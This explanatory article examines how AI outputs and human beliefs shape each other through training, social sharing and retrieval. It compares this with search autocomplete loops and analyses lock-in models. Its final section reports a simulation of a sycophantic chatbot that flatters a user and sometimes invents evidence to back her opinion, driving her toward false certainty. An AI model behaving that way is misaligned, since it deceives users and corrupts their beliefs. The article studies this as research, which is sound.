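# Feedback loops between AI outputs and human beliefs

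## How AI outputs and human beliefs come to shape each other

In the belief loop, AI output changes what people believe or write, and that changes later AI output. A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word. Developers train it on very large collections of writing, much of it from the public web. Some people who read the model's output change their wording or their views, then post their own writing online, where developers collect it to train the next model.

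Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, compare the feedback loop between AI outputs and human beliefs to an older one created by the printing press. Books changed what readers thought, and those readers then decided which books were worth printing next. That process took generations, but it may take only months or years with language models. Most of the models' influence also passes through private conversations that historians will not be able to read.

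### What a model learns from

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts the next word in a piece of text, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the true word slightly more likely next time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that begins "Instead of turning left, she turned" and could end in "right", "around" or "back". After millions of sentences, the predictions are good. The procedure doesn't distinguish grammar from opinion, so if most pages that mention a policy go on to call it unfair, "unfair" becomes a likely continuation in the same way that "right" did.

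Much of the text comes from web crawls, in which a program follows links and copies the pages it finds. Common Crawl, a foundation that publishes such copies every month, gathered 2.2 billion pages in November 2026. A good part of each crawl is new. In August 2026, 0.7 billion of the 2.14 billion pages came from addresses that no earlier crawl had visited (Common Crawl, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2026).

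Developers add their own material to the training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text. It lists Common Crawl, pages from OpenAI's own crawler up to about May 2026, conversations from users whose settings allow it, and synthetic data, which is training data produced by models, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 among others. GPT-6 Astra reached the European market on 3 September 2026, a few months after the last pages were crawled. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives July 2026 as both the end of its crawl and the month of release.

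OpenAI says it filters hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that collect personal information from its training data, but a plausible falsehood fits none of these categories. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists invented a disease to test whether AI knew it was fake* describes how Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher in Gothenburg, and her team invented an eye condition called bixonimania, which chatbots then began to present as real.

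Pretraining alone produces a model that continues text. To make it answer questions in ways people like, developers train it further on preference data, which records how people rated its answers or which of two answers they thought better. This training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. According to OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence*, the feedback comes from paid trainers, employees, testers who try to provoke bad behaviour, and users who permit it. Anthropic also collects it through the thumbs buttons under an answer.

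The people whose ratings are used to train AI models also use chatbots. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) object that developers treat preference data as an independent source of truth even though earlier models have already influenced the people who supply it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) similarly argues that what users see affects what they come to find desirable, and that their later choices train the next model. Training on user feedback may be riskier than training on ordinary text. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that repeated training on a model's own text mostly did not strengthen its traits, but warns that repeated updates on user feedback easily could if users keep rewarding a trait such as flattery.

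### One framing, once around the loop

Suppose a city council wants to charge drivers for entering the centre, and a resident who is thinking about clean air asks a chatbot about the plan. The answer contains nothing false, but it treats the charge mainly as a question of fairness to commuters on low wages and puts clean air third.

After reading the model's answer, the resident thinks of the charge as a question of fairness. A week later she writes a comment on a neighbourhood forum, in her own words, that opens with the low-wage commuters. A crawler copies the page, and the comment ends up in a training set. Training on it adjusts the next model's weights to make sentences like hers slightly more likely. When a resident of another city asks that model about a different charge, the answer again starts with fairness, an opening that is now slightly more likely than before.

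One comment among billions of pages has almost no effect. The loop matters only if many people move in the same direction, which they might, because they are asking the same few models. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, contrast machine suggestions, which are correlated at their source, with ordinary human innovation, which starts in many unconnected places. They also stress that a turn of the loop can fail in many ways. The resident might have ignored the answer or never posted anything. Her neighbours might have raised fairness anyway, in which case a before-and-after comparison could not fairly credit the chatbot with any change.

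Her comment is AI-shaped text, which means text that AI wrote or edited, or that a person wrote under AI's influence. If she had let the chatbot polish it, the comment would also be hidden synthetic data, which is text that counts as human in a training set although AI helped write it. But she wrote it herself, so it contains no AI-written text for a detector to find. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno therefore place the belief loop "one step upstream" of model collapse, the decline that occurs when successive generations of models are trained on model output. Even if developers keep machine text out of a training set, they can't recover what people would have written without ever consulting AI.

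The feedback loop can run through people's decisions as well as their writing. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which people working with a moderately biased system followed its racial preferences almost exactly. Real hiring decisions made this way would become records that later models could learn from.

At least one phrase, "vegetative electron microscopy", has gone through much of this feedback loop. It means nothing, yet it turned up in a string of scientific papers. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who hunts for research fraud, suspected that the phrase arose when someone scanned a two-column article from 1959 and ran the columns together. He suspected that an AI model then picked it up and reproduced it in text that authors copied into their papers. Retraction Watch reported his guess in *As a nonsense phrase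 of shady provenance makes the rounds*. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025) traced the phrase to a glitch in AI training data and called it a "digital fossil" that is nearly impossible to remove.

### The training loop, the social loop and retrieval

The resident's comment can reach the next model through the training loop, the part of the cycle in which developers train a new model on text or ratings that an earlier model influenced. The loop is slow because each pass takes as long as building and releasing a model.

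Her neighbours read her comment and repeat the argument at a council meeting. Some of them ask the same chatbot and get the same framing, which a neighbour has now endorsed. This is the social loop, in which people repeat, select and reuse AI wording or views among themselves without any developer retraining a model. As Liapis and Panagopoulos point out, it also shapes much of the material later available to the training loop, because a crawler can only collect what people have kept in circulation.

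People ask AI for advice on health, law, money and relationships, but they also encounter its output when they communicate with each other. They read AI summaries of videos on YouTube and AI explanations of other people's posts on X, and for more than two years LinkedIn offered to improve their posts with AI before they published them. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such editing in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They asked nine language models to edit human-written texts on 13 contested topics while preserving the voice and meaning. The edits still leaned in particular directions, such as toward gun control and against atheism.

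They then added this bias to a simulation of a real Twitter network with about 80,000 users. Each simulated user's opinion depended partly on where it started and partly on the people they read, and 60 percent of users let one fixed model, Google's gemma-3-12b-it, edit everything they posted about abortion. Average opinion moved in the direction of the model's bias, and in the most extreme setting it moved by 8.9 times the bias that a single round of editing introduced. The simulation shows that bias can be amplified without retraining the model, though the users were modeled with equations and the size of the effect depends on how stubborn they are assumed to be.

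Retrieval is the third way back. Many chatbots search the web while composing an answer and read the pages they find. A page can therefore influence an answer as soon as the search tool finds it, without any change to the model's weights. That influence mostly stops if the owner deletes the page, whereas a page used in training can still affect the model after it is deleted. Some of the pages chatbots find were written by AI. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* relays tests by the Guardian in which ChatGPT drew on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by the AI of a rival company, xAI. beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* quotes a report by The Verge that Google's and Microsoft's tools have cited it too, though it was still a minor source overall. If the city's chatbot found the resident's comment and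 cited it as local opinion, the model would be relying on a page it had helped to write.

Double counting is the mistake of treating one piece of evidence as two because it has come back through another source. It can happen within a single conversation. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied cases where a user quotes one observation, summarizes it and gives it back to the model, so that the model receives several reports of a single fact. They trained two small models to use information about where each report came from. After eight such relays, the models' confidence had drifted 89 to 91 percent less than that of models without this training. However, the researchers supplied the history of each report, which rarely accompanies a forum comment.

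### Four outcomes that people run together

A study can find that the loop changed something without showing that it changed what the reader of the study is worried about.

A change in people's wording is the easiest outcome to detect and the least alarming. A chemist who picks up an adverb that a chatbot uses often still believes the same things about her compounds. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno say the spread of AI vocabulary into papers and podcasts is a sign of influence on expression, but not evidence that people have handed over their decisions.

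AI can change the opinion a text expresses without changing the writer's own opinion. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports from three studies that AI help significantly alters the meaning of what people write. A person who accepts such an edit without much thought may publish a stronger view than she holds. Her followers then read that stronger view, and web crawlers copy it. Conversely, a chatbot can persuade someone who then argues the case entirely in his own words.

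Diversity loss occurs when people's or models' texts and ideas come to differ less from one another, whether or not they become less accurate. For example, when nearly everyone accepted that the Earth goes round the Sun, diversity fell and knowledge grew. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno review experiments on AI-assisted writing in which individual stories got better but the stories as a group became more alike. Opinions can also change without any loss of diversity. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) describes a case where users choose models by political camp and their feedback pushes the models apart.

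A belief can be false only if there is a fact it gets wrong. The resident who switched from clean air to fairness therefore made no error. Someone who believes she has bixonimania, a made-up disease, is mistaken, but if only a few people share her belief, it increases the variety of beliefs in the world.

### How a small bias can grow

Simple arithmetic shows why people who agree about every step of the loop can still disagree about its size. In this example, opinion runs from 0 to 100 points. People give weight *a* to the model and weight 1 − *a* to their own starting view. Each new model outputs people's current opinion plus a bias of *b* points.

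The first model stands *b* points away from the public, so people move by *ab*. The next model learns the moved opinion and adds its own *b*, and people now stand *ab* + *a*²*b* from where they began. Every further turn adds a smaller term, and the sum approaches

*ab* / (1 − *a*).

With a bias of 10 points, the shift in opinion comes out as follows.

| Weight on the model, *a* | After 1 turn | After 2 turns | After 10 turns | Long run |
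|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 17.1 | 58.6 | 90 |

Here *a* is the loop strength, the fraction of a change in belief that returns after one full turn of the loop. When *a* is below one half, the public ends up closer to its starting view than a single model's bias would suggest, and when it is above one half, the loop amplifies the bias. At 0.9, an experiment that exposed people to a model once would detect only 9 points of the eventual 90-point shift.

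This is a special case of the equation that Tsirtsis and colleagues derived for their network. Their general version predicts a smaller shift because the AI pulls opinions toward a fixed resting point, and the pull weakens as opinions approach it. If people put a weight of 0.9 on what they read and each edit moves an opinion a tenth of the way to the resting point, the long-run shift is 4.7 times the initial bias, compared with 9 times under the simple formula. The simple formula also doesn't account for the ends of the scale, since a public that starts at 50 has no room to move 90 points.

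The example also assumes that people never abandon their "starting" view, which prevents drift, meaning lasting movement in one direction. If they forget that view and compare the model with whatever they believed last year, every turn adds another *ab*, and the drift continues to the end of the scale. Even with *a* at only 0.1, that adds one point every turn.

### Where the main views part

Four views of where the loop leads start from these same steps.

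- **The loop fixes false beliefs in place.** People and models each take the other's echo for independent evidence, so confidence keeps growing until new facts no longer shift it, a result that Qiu and colleagues prove for a simple mathematical model.
- **The loop reduces the supply of new knowledge.** People who can get an answer from a machine do less finding out, and publish less for anyone else, or any later model, to learn from.
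- **The loop can correct human error.** A model may draw on more evidence than its reader has, in which case *b* points toward the truth and repetition helps.
- **The loop is too weak to steer beliefs.** Readers take up little of what they see and training dilutes what they write, so *a* stays small.

The first and last disagree about how much of a model's view a reader adopts and how much of the reader's view the next model absorbs. The dispute between lock-in and correction is over whether the model's answer contains independent evidence or only what people already thought. The worry about new knowledge is about whether the resident, when she sits down to write, has found out anything that the chatbot did not tell her.

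## Search suggestions: an earlier loop between users and machines

Search engines had a feedback loop with their users long before chatbots did. A search engine suggests queries, people pick some of them, and the engine uses records of those picks to produce later suggestions. Google first offered suggestions in 2004 as an optional tool and made them standard in 2008, according to *Can Search Suggestions Impact What We Search for Online?* (Epstein, 2017). This loop is simpler than the one involving language models, and researchers have measured several of its parts and found ways to weaken it.

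### How a search becomes a suggestion

Search engines log the queries people submit. Autocomplete, which offers to finish a query while someone is typing it, finds logged queries that match the letters typed so far and ranks them. Mitra, Shokouhi and colleagues explain in *On User Interactions with Query Auto-Completion* (2014) that the ranking traditionally depended on how often people had searched for each query before. When someone types "best star trek", for example, Google looks for common continuations such as "series" or "episodes". The related searches shown alongside the results are usually logged queries too, made by other people on the same subject.

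Suppose a man types "why is my cat" and picks "why is my cat sneezing" from the list. In a simple count of the search log, his search is the same as one by someone who typed every letter. He may have wanted to ask about sneezing all along, or he may have had a vaguer worry and taken the first suggestion that came close. Mitra and colleagues assumed in their analysis that people had wanted the query they submitted, although they noted that the suggestions probably influenced it. A search company that makes the same assumption will count some searches shaped by its own suggestions as evidence of what people already wanted to know.

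### Why people pick the top suggestion

Mitra and colleagues analysed about 1.6 million queries submitted to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, in February 2014. People used the second suggestion less than 40 percent as often as the first. That could be because of its position or because the first suggestion was usually better, and the log alone isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

Later that year, Hofmann, Mitra and colleagues separated them with an experiment in *An Eye-tracking Study of User Interactions with Query Auto Completion*. They gave 25 people 14 search tasks, such as finding the height of Machu Picchu, and tracked their eye movements. For about half the tasks, the suggestions appeared in the search engine's normal order. For the rest, the researchers shuffled them, which none of the participants noticed.

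People chose the top suggestion in 16.3 percent of searches with the normal order and 16.9 percent with the shuffled one. They looked at it for about as long in both cases, 555 milliseconds with the normal order and 524 with the shuffled one. When the good suggestions had moved down the list, people didn't search further to find them, so they submitted different queries, and they visited about 17 percent more pages to finish a task. The sample was small and the tasks all had definite answers, but the shuffling makes it hard to attribute the preference for the top suggestion to its quality.

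Habit may explain part of it. In material submitted to the US Senate, Epstein (2023) described an experiment with ranked search results, not suggestions. Some participants first did five practice searches in which the right answer was never in the top two results. They then read search results biased toward one of two British politicians, and the number who would vote for that politician rose by 17.1 percent. Among participants whose practice searches had not broken the habit of trusting the top results, the number rose by 34.6 percent. Epstein thinks people learn from everyday factual searches that the top result is right, then extend that trust to political questions, which have no single right answer.

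### A worked example with two queries

Suppose people with the same problem type either query A or query B. Of these people, 40 percent (*s* = 0.4) follow whatever the search engine suggests. The other 60 percent ignore suggestions, and 45 percent of them want A. If the followers have the same preferences, A would get 45 percent of searches without suggestions.

First, let the search engine suggest each query in proportion to its share of the latest log. If A's share was *x*, its next share is

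0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4*x* = 0.27 + 0.4*x*.

When *x* is 0.45, the next share is also 0.45. If A's share starts above or below 0.45, the gap shrinks to 0.4 of its size each round, so *s* is the loop strength here.

If the search engine suggests only the leading query and A leads, A gets all the followers and ends up with 27 + 40 = 67 percent. If B leads, A gets only the 27 percent who chose it unprompted.

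| What the search engine suggests | A's early share | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, in proportion to the log | 60% | 51% | 47% | 45% |
| Both, in proportion to the log | 40% | 43% | 44% | 45% |
| Only the leading query | 60% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Only the leading query | 40% | 27% | 27% | 27% |

Under the second rule, a passing news story that put A ahead for a week could keep it ahead for good, even though most people prefer B. Anyone who read the log would find A twice as popular as B. With these preferences, A can keep an undeserved lead even with few followers, as long as *s* is above about 9 percent.

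Real search engines fall between the two rules because they show several suggestions in order. Suppose that of every seven people who follow a suggestion, five choose the top one and two choose the second, which matches the 40 percent ratio from Bing. A then settles at 56 percent if it starts on top and 38 percent if it starts second. Position alone could therefore keep the less popular query on top, although part of the Bing ratio probably reflects better suggestions in the top position.

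### Stereotypes in the suggestions

The linguists Paul Baker and Amanda Potts of Lancaster University raised the possibility of such a loop in *Why do white people have thin lips?* (2013). They typed the beginnings of questions about social groups, such as "why are blacks", into Google, collected 2,690 suggested completions and sorted them by the qualities mentioned. Baker (2013) wrote in *In the press* that, of the 12 groups, male, black and gay people attracted the most negative stereotypes. For "why do gay", the suggestions included "men have high voices" and "men lisp".

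Cision's *Don't be Evil?*, a press release from the journal's publisher, quotes Baker and Potts's explanation of why these questions persist. They say Google suggests a question because many people have asked it, and people then click it more often, which keeps it on the list. This is plausible, but they had only the suggestions and no record of who clicked on them, so they couldn't tell how popular the questions would have been if Google had never suggested them. Negative questions were also common outside the stereotyped groups. The comparison word "people" produced the highest proportion of them, mostly about why people hurt each other.

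Baker and Potts did not test how the suggestions affect readers. When the Mail Online covered the study under the short title "Is Google making us RACIST?", Potts objected that this reversed their argument that users may have made Google racist. Her reply, CASS's *Beyond ‘auto-complete search forms’* (2013), also describes what Nic Subtirelu, a linguistics student, found by following the links for one of the offensive questions. Some pages contained traces of white supremacist pseudoscience, but others answered with evolutionary biology and criticised the question for overgeneralising. Someone who clicks on a stereotyped question may therefore end up with a less stereotyped view.

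Researchers have since studied other platforms, but *Examining Racial Stereotypes in YouTube Autocomplete Suggestions* (2024) notes that most earlier work focused on the output of general search engines, especially Google. Researchers can identify the stereotypes a system repeats by studying its output, but they can't tell from output alone how many people adopt them.

### Whether suggestions can shift votes

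The psychologist Robert Epstein has tried to measure the effect on opinions directly. In *The Search Suggestion Effect (SSE)* (Epstein, Mohr and Martinez, 2018), 661 people from 49 US states read about two candidates for prime minister of Australia and then used a mock search engine. Most of them saw one candidate's name in the search bar with four suggestions below it. Clicking a positive suggestion led to results that favoured that candidate, and clicking a negative one led to results that favoured the opponent. A control group saw no suggestions and went straight to biased results. Everyone could read for up to 15 minutes before answering questions about their preferences again.

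| What participants saw | Shift in voting preference |
|---|---|
| No suggestions, only biased results | 37.1% toward the favoured candidate |
| Four positive suggestions | 35.6% toward the candidate in the search bar |
| Three positive and one negative | 1.8% toward the candidate in the search bar |
| Four negative suggestions | 43.4% away from the candidate in the search bar |

The most informative finding about suggestions is that the single negative one attracted more than 40 percent of clicks, compared with 25 percent under an even split. The large shifts in opinion came from what people read afterwards. Adding positive suggestions to biased results made almost no difference, since the first two groups shifted by nearly the same amount. The small shift in the third group also fits this explanation. If 57 percent of its members had shifted like the second group and 43 percent like the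 fourth, the average shift would have been 1.6 percent.

The experimenters made clicks on negative suggestions lead to results favouring the opponent. A real search engine may not work that way, because a search for a politician's scandal can turn up her defence as well as the accusation.

Epstein and colleagues also claim that suggestions could turn a 50/50 split among undecided voters into 90/10. They get this by adding the 35.6 and 43.4 percent shifts, which occurred in different people. In his Senate material, Epstein defines the main measure as the percentage increase in the number of people who would vote for the favoured candidate. By that definition, an evenly split group would move to about 68/32 in one condition and 72/28 in the other, or 70/30 on average. A 90/10 split would require each voter to go through both manipulations and the two effects to add up, which the experiment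 didn't test.

The participants also knew little about the foreign politicians they were choosing between, and they chose after a single session. Epstein acknowledges both limits in his similar experiments on ranked results, and he points to a study of more than 2,000 undecided voters during India's 2014 election, in which he reports shifts above 60 percent in some demographic groups. Brookings' *Can search results swing an election?*, a sceptical article about the study, describes a more modest effect, with voters about 12 percent more likely to favour the candidate their results promoted.

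### How suggestions may have misled a flu forecast

Suggestions can also distort what other people learn from search logs. Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. Its developers had compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, to find terms that rose and fell with the flu. In early 2013 it predicted more than twice the CDC's figure, and its estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011.

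Google had changed its search engine in the meantime. In June 2011 it announced that it was suggesting additional search terms alongside its results, and in February 2012 it announced that it was listing possible diagnoses when people searched for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough". Someone who looked up the flu out of curiosity might now see a suggestion about flu treatments and click on it. Flu Trends could then count that click as a sign of illness, although nobody else had fallen ill.

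The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, closely tracked the system's errors, but that doesn't prove the suggestions caused the errors. Alarming news coverage may have contributed in the winter of 2012–13, though it can't easily explain two years of overestimates. The original method was also prone to picking up terms that were popular in winter but unrelated to flu.

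The CDC's count of doctor visits was independent evidence because it didn't depend on what Google suggested. It exposed the error in Flu Trends and could also have reduced it. A projection from older CDC data had an average error of 0.311, compared with 0.486 for Flu Trends, and combining the two lowered the error to 0.232. The search data were still useful, but only after someone had checked them against a source outside the loop.

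### Ways to weaken the loop

A search engine can test the effect of its suggestions most directly through random exploration, changing the suggestions or their order for a randomly chosen share of users. Hofmann and colleagues recommend a targeted version of this. In *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems*, Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues (2018) report a similar test on article recommendations, much larger than Hofmann and colleagues' study. They analysed ten million recommendations, some in shuffled order, and found a strong relationship between an article's rank and whether people clicked on it.

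Randomising would solve the two-query puzzle. Suppose A leads with 67 percent, and the company suggests A to one random group and B to another. In the first group 67 percent search for A, and in the second only 27 percent do. The 40-point gap is the share of people who follow suggestions. The 27 percent who chose A against the suggestion came from the 60 percent who don't follow suggestions, so the true preference for A is 27/60, or 45 percent. The drawback is that some users get worse suggestions during the test.

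Once a company knows how much position matters, it can correct the rest of its log without randomising everything. *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback* (2022) uses a model in which the probability of a click on an item at position *k* is

*α*ₖ*R* + *β*ₖ,

where *R* is the probability that a user prefers the item. The number *α*ₖ captures how much that preference counts at position *k*, and *β*ₖ captures clicks that people make because they trust a high position. Suppose *α* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.2 at the top, while they are 0.2 and 0.02 at the fourth position. An item that 30 percent of users prefer would then get clicks 38 percent of the time at the top and 8 percent of the time in fourth place. Subtracting *β* and dividing by *α* gives 30 percent in both cases.

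This correction only works with the right values, and *Revisiting the Examination Hypothesis with Query Specific Position Bias* (2010) found that the effect of position varies with the kind of information people are looking for. It also needs clicks to correct. *Learning from User Interactions with Rankings* (2020) distinguishes items that users rarely notice from items that the system never displays, and some methods fail when there are items that are never displayed. If nobody has seen a suggestion, the company has no clicks from which to estimate its appeal and has to try showing it.

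Correcting the log also doesn't remove the influence of the suggestions. In the example, the corrected log would show that most people prefer B. But if the search engine then suggested only B, B would get 73 percent of searches instead of the 55 percent it would get unaided. To keep B at 55 percent, the company would also have to show both queries in proportion to the corrected figures.

Even an accurate measure of what users prefer may be a poor guide to what would help them. Block and Joachims (2022), in *Counterfactual Learning To Rank for Utility-Maximizing Query Autocompletion*, point out that people often don't know which query will find what they need. Their method judges a suggestion by whether people go on to click or buy something in its results. This is useful in a music shop, but a search company couldn't use it to tell whether a popular answer to a political question was true.

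Removal policies cover individual suggestions that a company considers harmful. Google says on its help page that automated systems try to block violent, hateful, sexually explicit and dangerous suggestions, and those unlikely to lead to reliable content, such as rumours after a news event. Staff remove prohibited suggestions that get through, along with close variants. Google also prohibits suggestions for or against a politician or party, claims about the integrity of elections, and potentially hazardous health claims. If Google applied the rule on politicians and parties evenly, it would prevent the manipulation that Epstein fears, in which a company hides negative suggestions for only one candidate.

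Removing a suggestion stops it from collecting more clicks and gives an advantage to whatever replaces it, but people can still type the query themselves. Users can report a prediction, although Google warns that it might not remove the prediction. Participants in Information Matters' *Users' Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions* (2026) wanted more control, including tools to block or mute suggestions and filter out words. According to Google's help page, predictions also depend on language, location, current trends and the user's past searches, but the page doesn't discuss random exploration or correction of the logs.

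### How far the comparison with language models goes

Like search companies, language model developers can't tell from their data what people would have written without the machine. The choice of what to display also matters in both cases. A chatbot that gives everyone the most common framing of an issue resembles a search engine that suggests only the leading query. If its answers varied in proportion to how common each view is in its training data, it would be closer to the proportional rule.

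The remedies are harder to transfer. A search company can record what it suggested, in what order, and what the user did a few seconds later. A forum comment rarely has such a record, so a developer has no *α* or *β* to correct it with. A chatbot company could randomise its own answers and look for effects in later conversations, but it couldn't track what users wrote elsewhere.

Autocomplete also contributes much less than a language model. It mostly suggests queries that users have already made, and a person can search for a claim without believing it. A language model writes new text, answers the question and gives reasons. Those reasons may persuade someone who would have ignored a bare suggestion, but they may also contain evidence she lacked or an error she can spot. The share of people who click on suggestions is therefore a poor estimate of how much weight readers give a model's answer.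 Predictive text in writing tools is somewhere in between, since it adds words to a person's own sentence.

Search suggestions are becoming more like language models. According to Google's help page, autocomplete may now predict words and phrases partly from "word patterns found across the web". In May 2026, Google's *A new era for AI Search* announced a new search box with AI-powered suggestions that "go beyond autocomplete". If a model writes the suggestion, a question that no user has asked can enter the search log as soon as someone clicks on it.

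## The view that the loop fixes false beliefs in place

Lock-in occurs when a belief becomes so dominant that new evidence no longer shifts it. The argument that the belief loop leads to lock-in is based on double counting, since users treat a chatbot's answer as a second opinion even though it partly repeats their own. Qiu and colleagues proved that in their mathematical model, the whole group settles on a false estimate if there is enough trust on both sides.

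Suppose a resident of the city in the earlier example has watched the roads and expects the charge to cut traffic by 30 percent. She tells the chatbot, and its developer trains it on her conversations. Some months later, the chatbot also answers about 30 percent. She counts this as support for her estimate, but the answer partly reflects what she told it, and she can't tell how much.

### How confidence passes around the loop

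In the mathematical model, *N* participants (one chatbot and *N* − 1 users) try to estimate an unknown number. In every round, each participant makes a new observation, which equals the true number plus random error. Each participant has a private belief, which is the average of their own observations, and an aggregate belief, which also takes into account what others have reported. Only the aggregate belief is visible to others.

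Each belief has a precision, the inverse of its variance, which measures how confidently it is held. If one observation has a precision of 1, ten independent observations together have a precision of 10.

A table of numbers called the trust matrix records how much each participant trusts each other one. A zero means ignoring the other's belief, and a number between 0 and 1 means discounting its stated precision by that factor. At 1 a participant takes the belief at face value, and above 1 they consider it more trustworthy than their own. The users don't talk to each other, so only two numbers matter. The chatbot trusts each user to degree λ₁, and each user trusts the chatbot to degree λ₂. Confidence then follows two rules:

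user's new confidence = number of own observations + λ₂ × chatbot's last confidence

chatbot's new confidence = number of own observations + λ₁ × sum of all users' last confidence

The new estimate is an average of the same inputs, weighted by their discounted precision. This would be correct if the reports were independent, but the chatbot's report already contains the users' earlier observations, which the users add again in every round.

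Confidence takes two rounds to travel from the users to the chatbot and back. On the way it is multiplied by

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂.

This number resembles loop strength, except that it applies to confidence and can exceed 1. When it is below 1, each echo is weaker than the last, and confidence grows linearly with the number of observations. When it is above 1, the echoes grow exponentially, while each person still adds one new observation per round.

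Qiu and colleagues use the example of *N* = 101. If trust is 0.1 in each direction, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is exactly the threshold. Slightly more trust on both sides is enough for lock-in, even though everyone still discounts everyone else's confidence almost tenfold. The two rules give the following figures for one user, measured in observations.

| Trust each way | (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ | Confidence after 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
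|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 13 | 27 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 33 | 120 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 1,019 | 1.05 million |

After 20 rounds, the 101 participants have made only 2,020 observations in total, but in the bottom row each user is as confident as if she had seen more than a million.

The same growth makes early errors hard to correct. With trust of 0.2, the first two rounds supply three quarters of the weight in the users' long-run estimate, however many rounds follow. Suppose the charge would cut traffic by 20 percent, but everyone relies on a faulty forecast of 40 percent for the first two rounds. All later evidence correctly points to 20 percent. A plain average would fall to 22 percent by round 20 and keep falling, but the estimate of users in the loop would stay at about 35 percent.

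### What the theorem proves

Qiu and colleagues found that everyone's beliefs converge on the truth with probability zero above the threshold and probability one at or below it. They checked this with 15 simulated runs at each setting. When the product was 0.9, beliefs approached the truth. At 1.0 they still tended toward it but were held with too much confidence, and at 1.1 they settled on a false value in every run.

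The printed theorem uses μ̂, the symbol for private beliefs, where it should use ν̂, the symbol for aggregate beliefs. Read literally, it is false, because a private belief is an average of independent observations and will approach the truth whatever the participants think of each other. The proof in the appendix measures the error in ν̂, so the intended claim is clear enough.

A more serious limitation is that "false" here means only "not exactly right". The errors in the mathematical model are random and independent, so the chatbot's averaging cancels most of them before they become fixed. With 101 participants and trust of 0.2, the error in the final estimate is typically less than a tenth of the error in a single observation. A user working alone would need more than a hundred observations to do as well.

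The users are still far too confident, and they have stopped learning. By round 20 they believe they are right to within about a thousandth of that error. But the large mistake in the traffic example came from the faulty forecast, which misled everyone in the same way at the start. The theorem doesn't require such shared errors, and without them lock-in might be fairly harmless.

### Whether trust is high enough

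The threshold looks easy to cross because the trust it requires falls as the number of users grows. With a million users, trust of just over 0.001 each way would be enough. Qiu and colleagues concede in a footnote that this doesn't make lock-in automatic for very large groups, because people trust each member of a large group less. They give the example of a poll of 5 million people, which may influence a reader less than a private talk with five friends.

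This concession matters a great deal. Suppose the chatbot's trust in each user shrinks in proportion to their number, so that λ₁ = 1/(*N* − 1). The product is then

(*N* − 1) × λ₂/(*N* − 1) = λ₂,

and the size of the group drops out. Lock-in now requires λ₂ to be above 1, which means that people must trust the chatbot more than themselves. If they trust it half as much (λ₂ = 0.5), a user's confidence settles at about three times what her own observations justify. In a large group even that is too modest, since her estimate now also draws on everyone else's observations and is as accurate as about 4.5 times her own.

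The shrinking version of λ₁ seems closer to real training, at least for pretraining. Adding up confidence person by person makes sense for independent witnesses, because a thousand of them provide more evidence than a hundred. But in pretraining, if 70 percent of the pages about a charge call it unfair, the model will tend to produce that view about 70 percent of the time, whether there are a thousand such pages or a million. That process doesn't clearly add up confidence in the way the theorem needs.

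Some people may well trust a chatbot more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues assert that people trust information more when it comes through a language model than when it comes from the raw sources. If so, λ₂ could exceed 1 on questions where users feel ignorant, but this is less plausible on questions where they have years of experience.

Qiu and colleagues also argue that personalising chatbots wouldn't help, because it would replace one big echo chamber with many small ones. But by their formula, the threshold for a chatbot with a single user is λ₁λ₂ = 1, and trust of 0.2 each way gives only 0.04. A private echo chamber needs at least one side to trust the other more than itself, as a chatbot that defers heavily to its user might.

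### When a chatbot defers to one user

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated such a chatbot. Their user starts by giving a 50 percent chance to each of two opposing claims, such as that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. In each of 100 rounds, she states an opinion, and the chatbot then looks at two new pieces of evidence that each point toward the truth 60 percent of the time. Some fraction of the time, it reports whatever will best support her opinion, making it up if necessary. Otherwise, it reports one of the two pieces at random. She updates her beliefs by the rules of probability, assuming the chatbot is impartial.

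The researchers ran 10,000 conversations for each setting and counted how often she reached 99 percent confidence in the false claim. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It was significantly more common even when the chatbot flattered her only 10 percent of the time, and it happened in half the conversations when the chatbot always flattered her. Evidence invented without regard to her opinion also misled her, but less often at every setting, so the feedback from her own views made her more likely to become confident in the false claim.

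Many of the other conversations ended with the user strongly confident in the truth. Flattery amplifies whichever view gets ahead, so a population of such users would split, whereas Qiu and colleagues' users all converge on one estimate.

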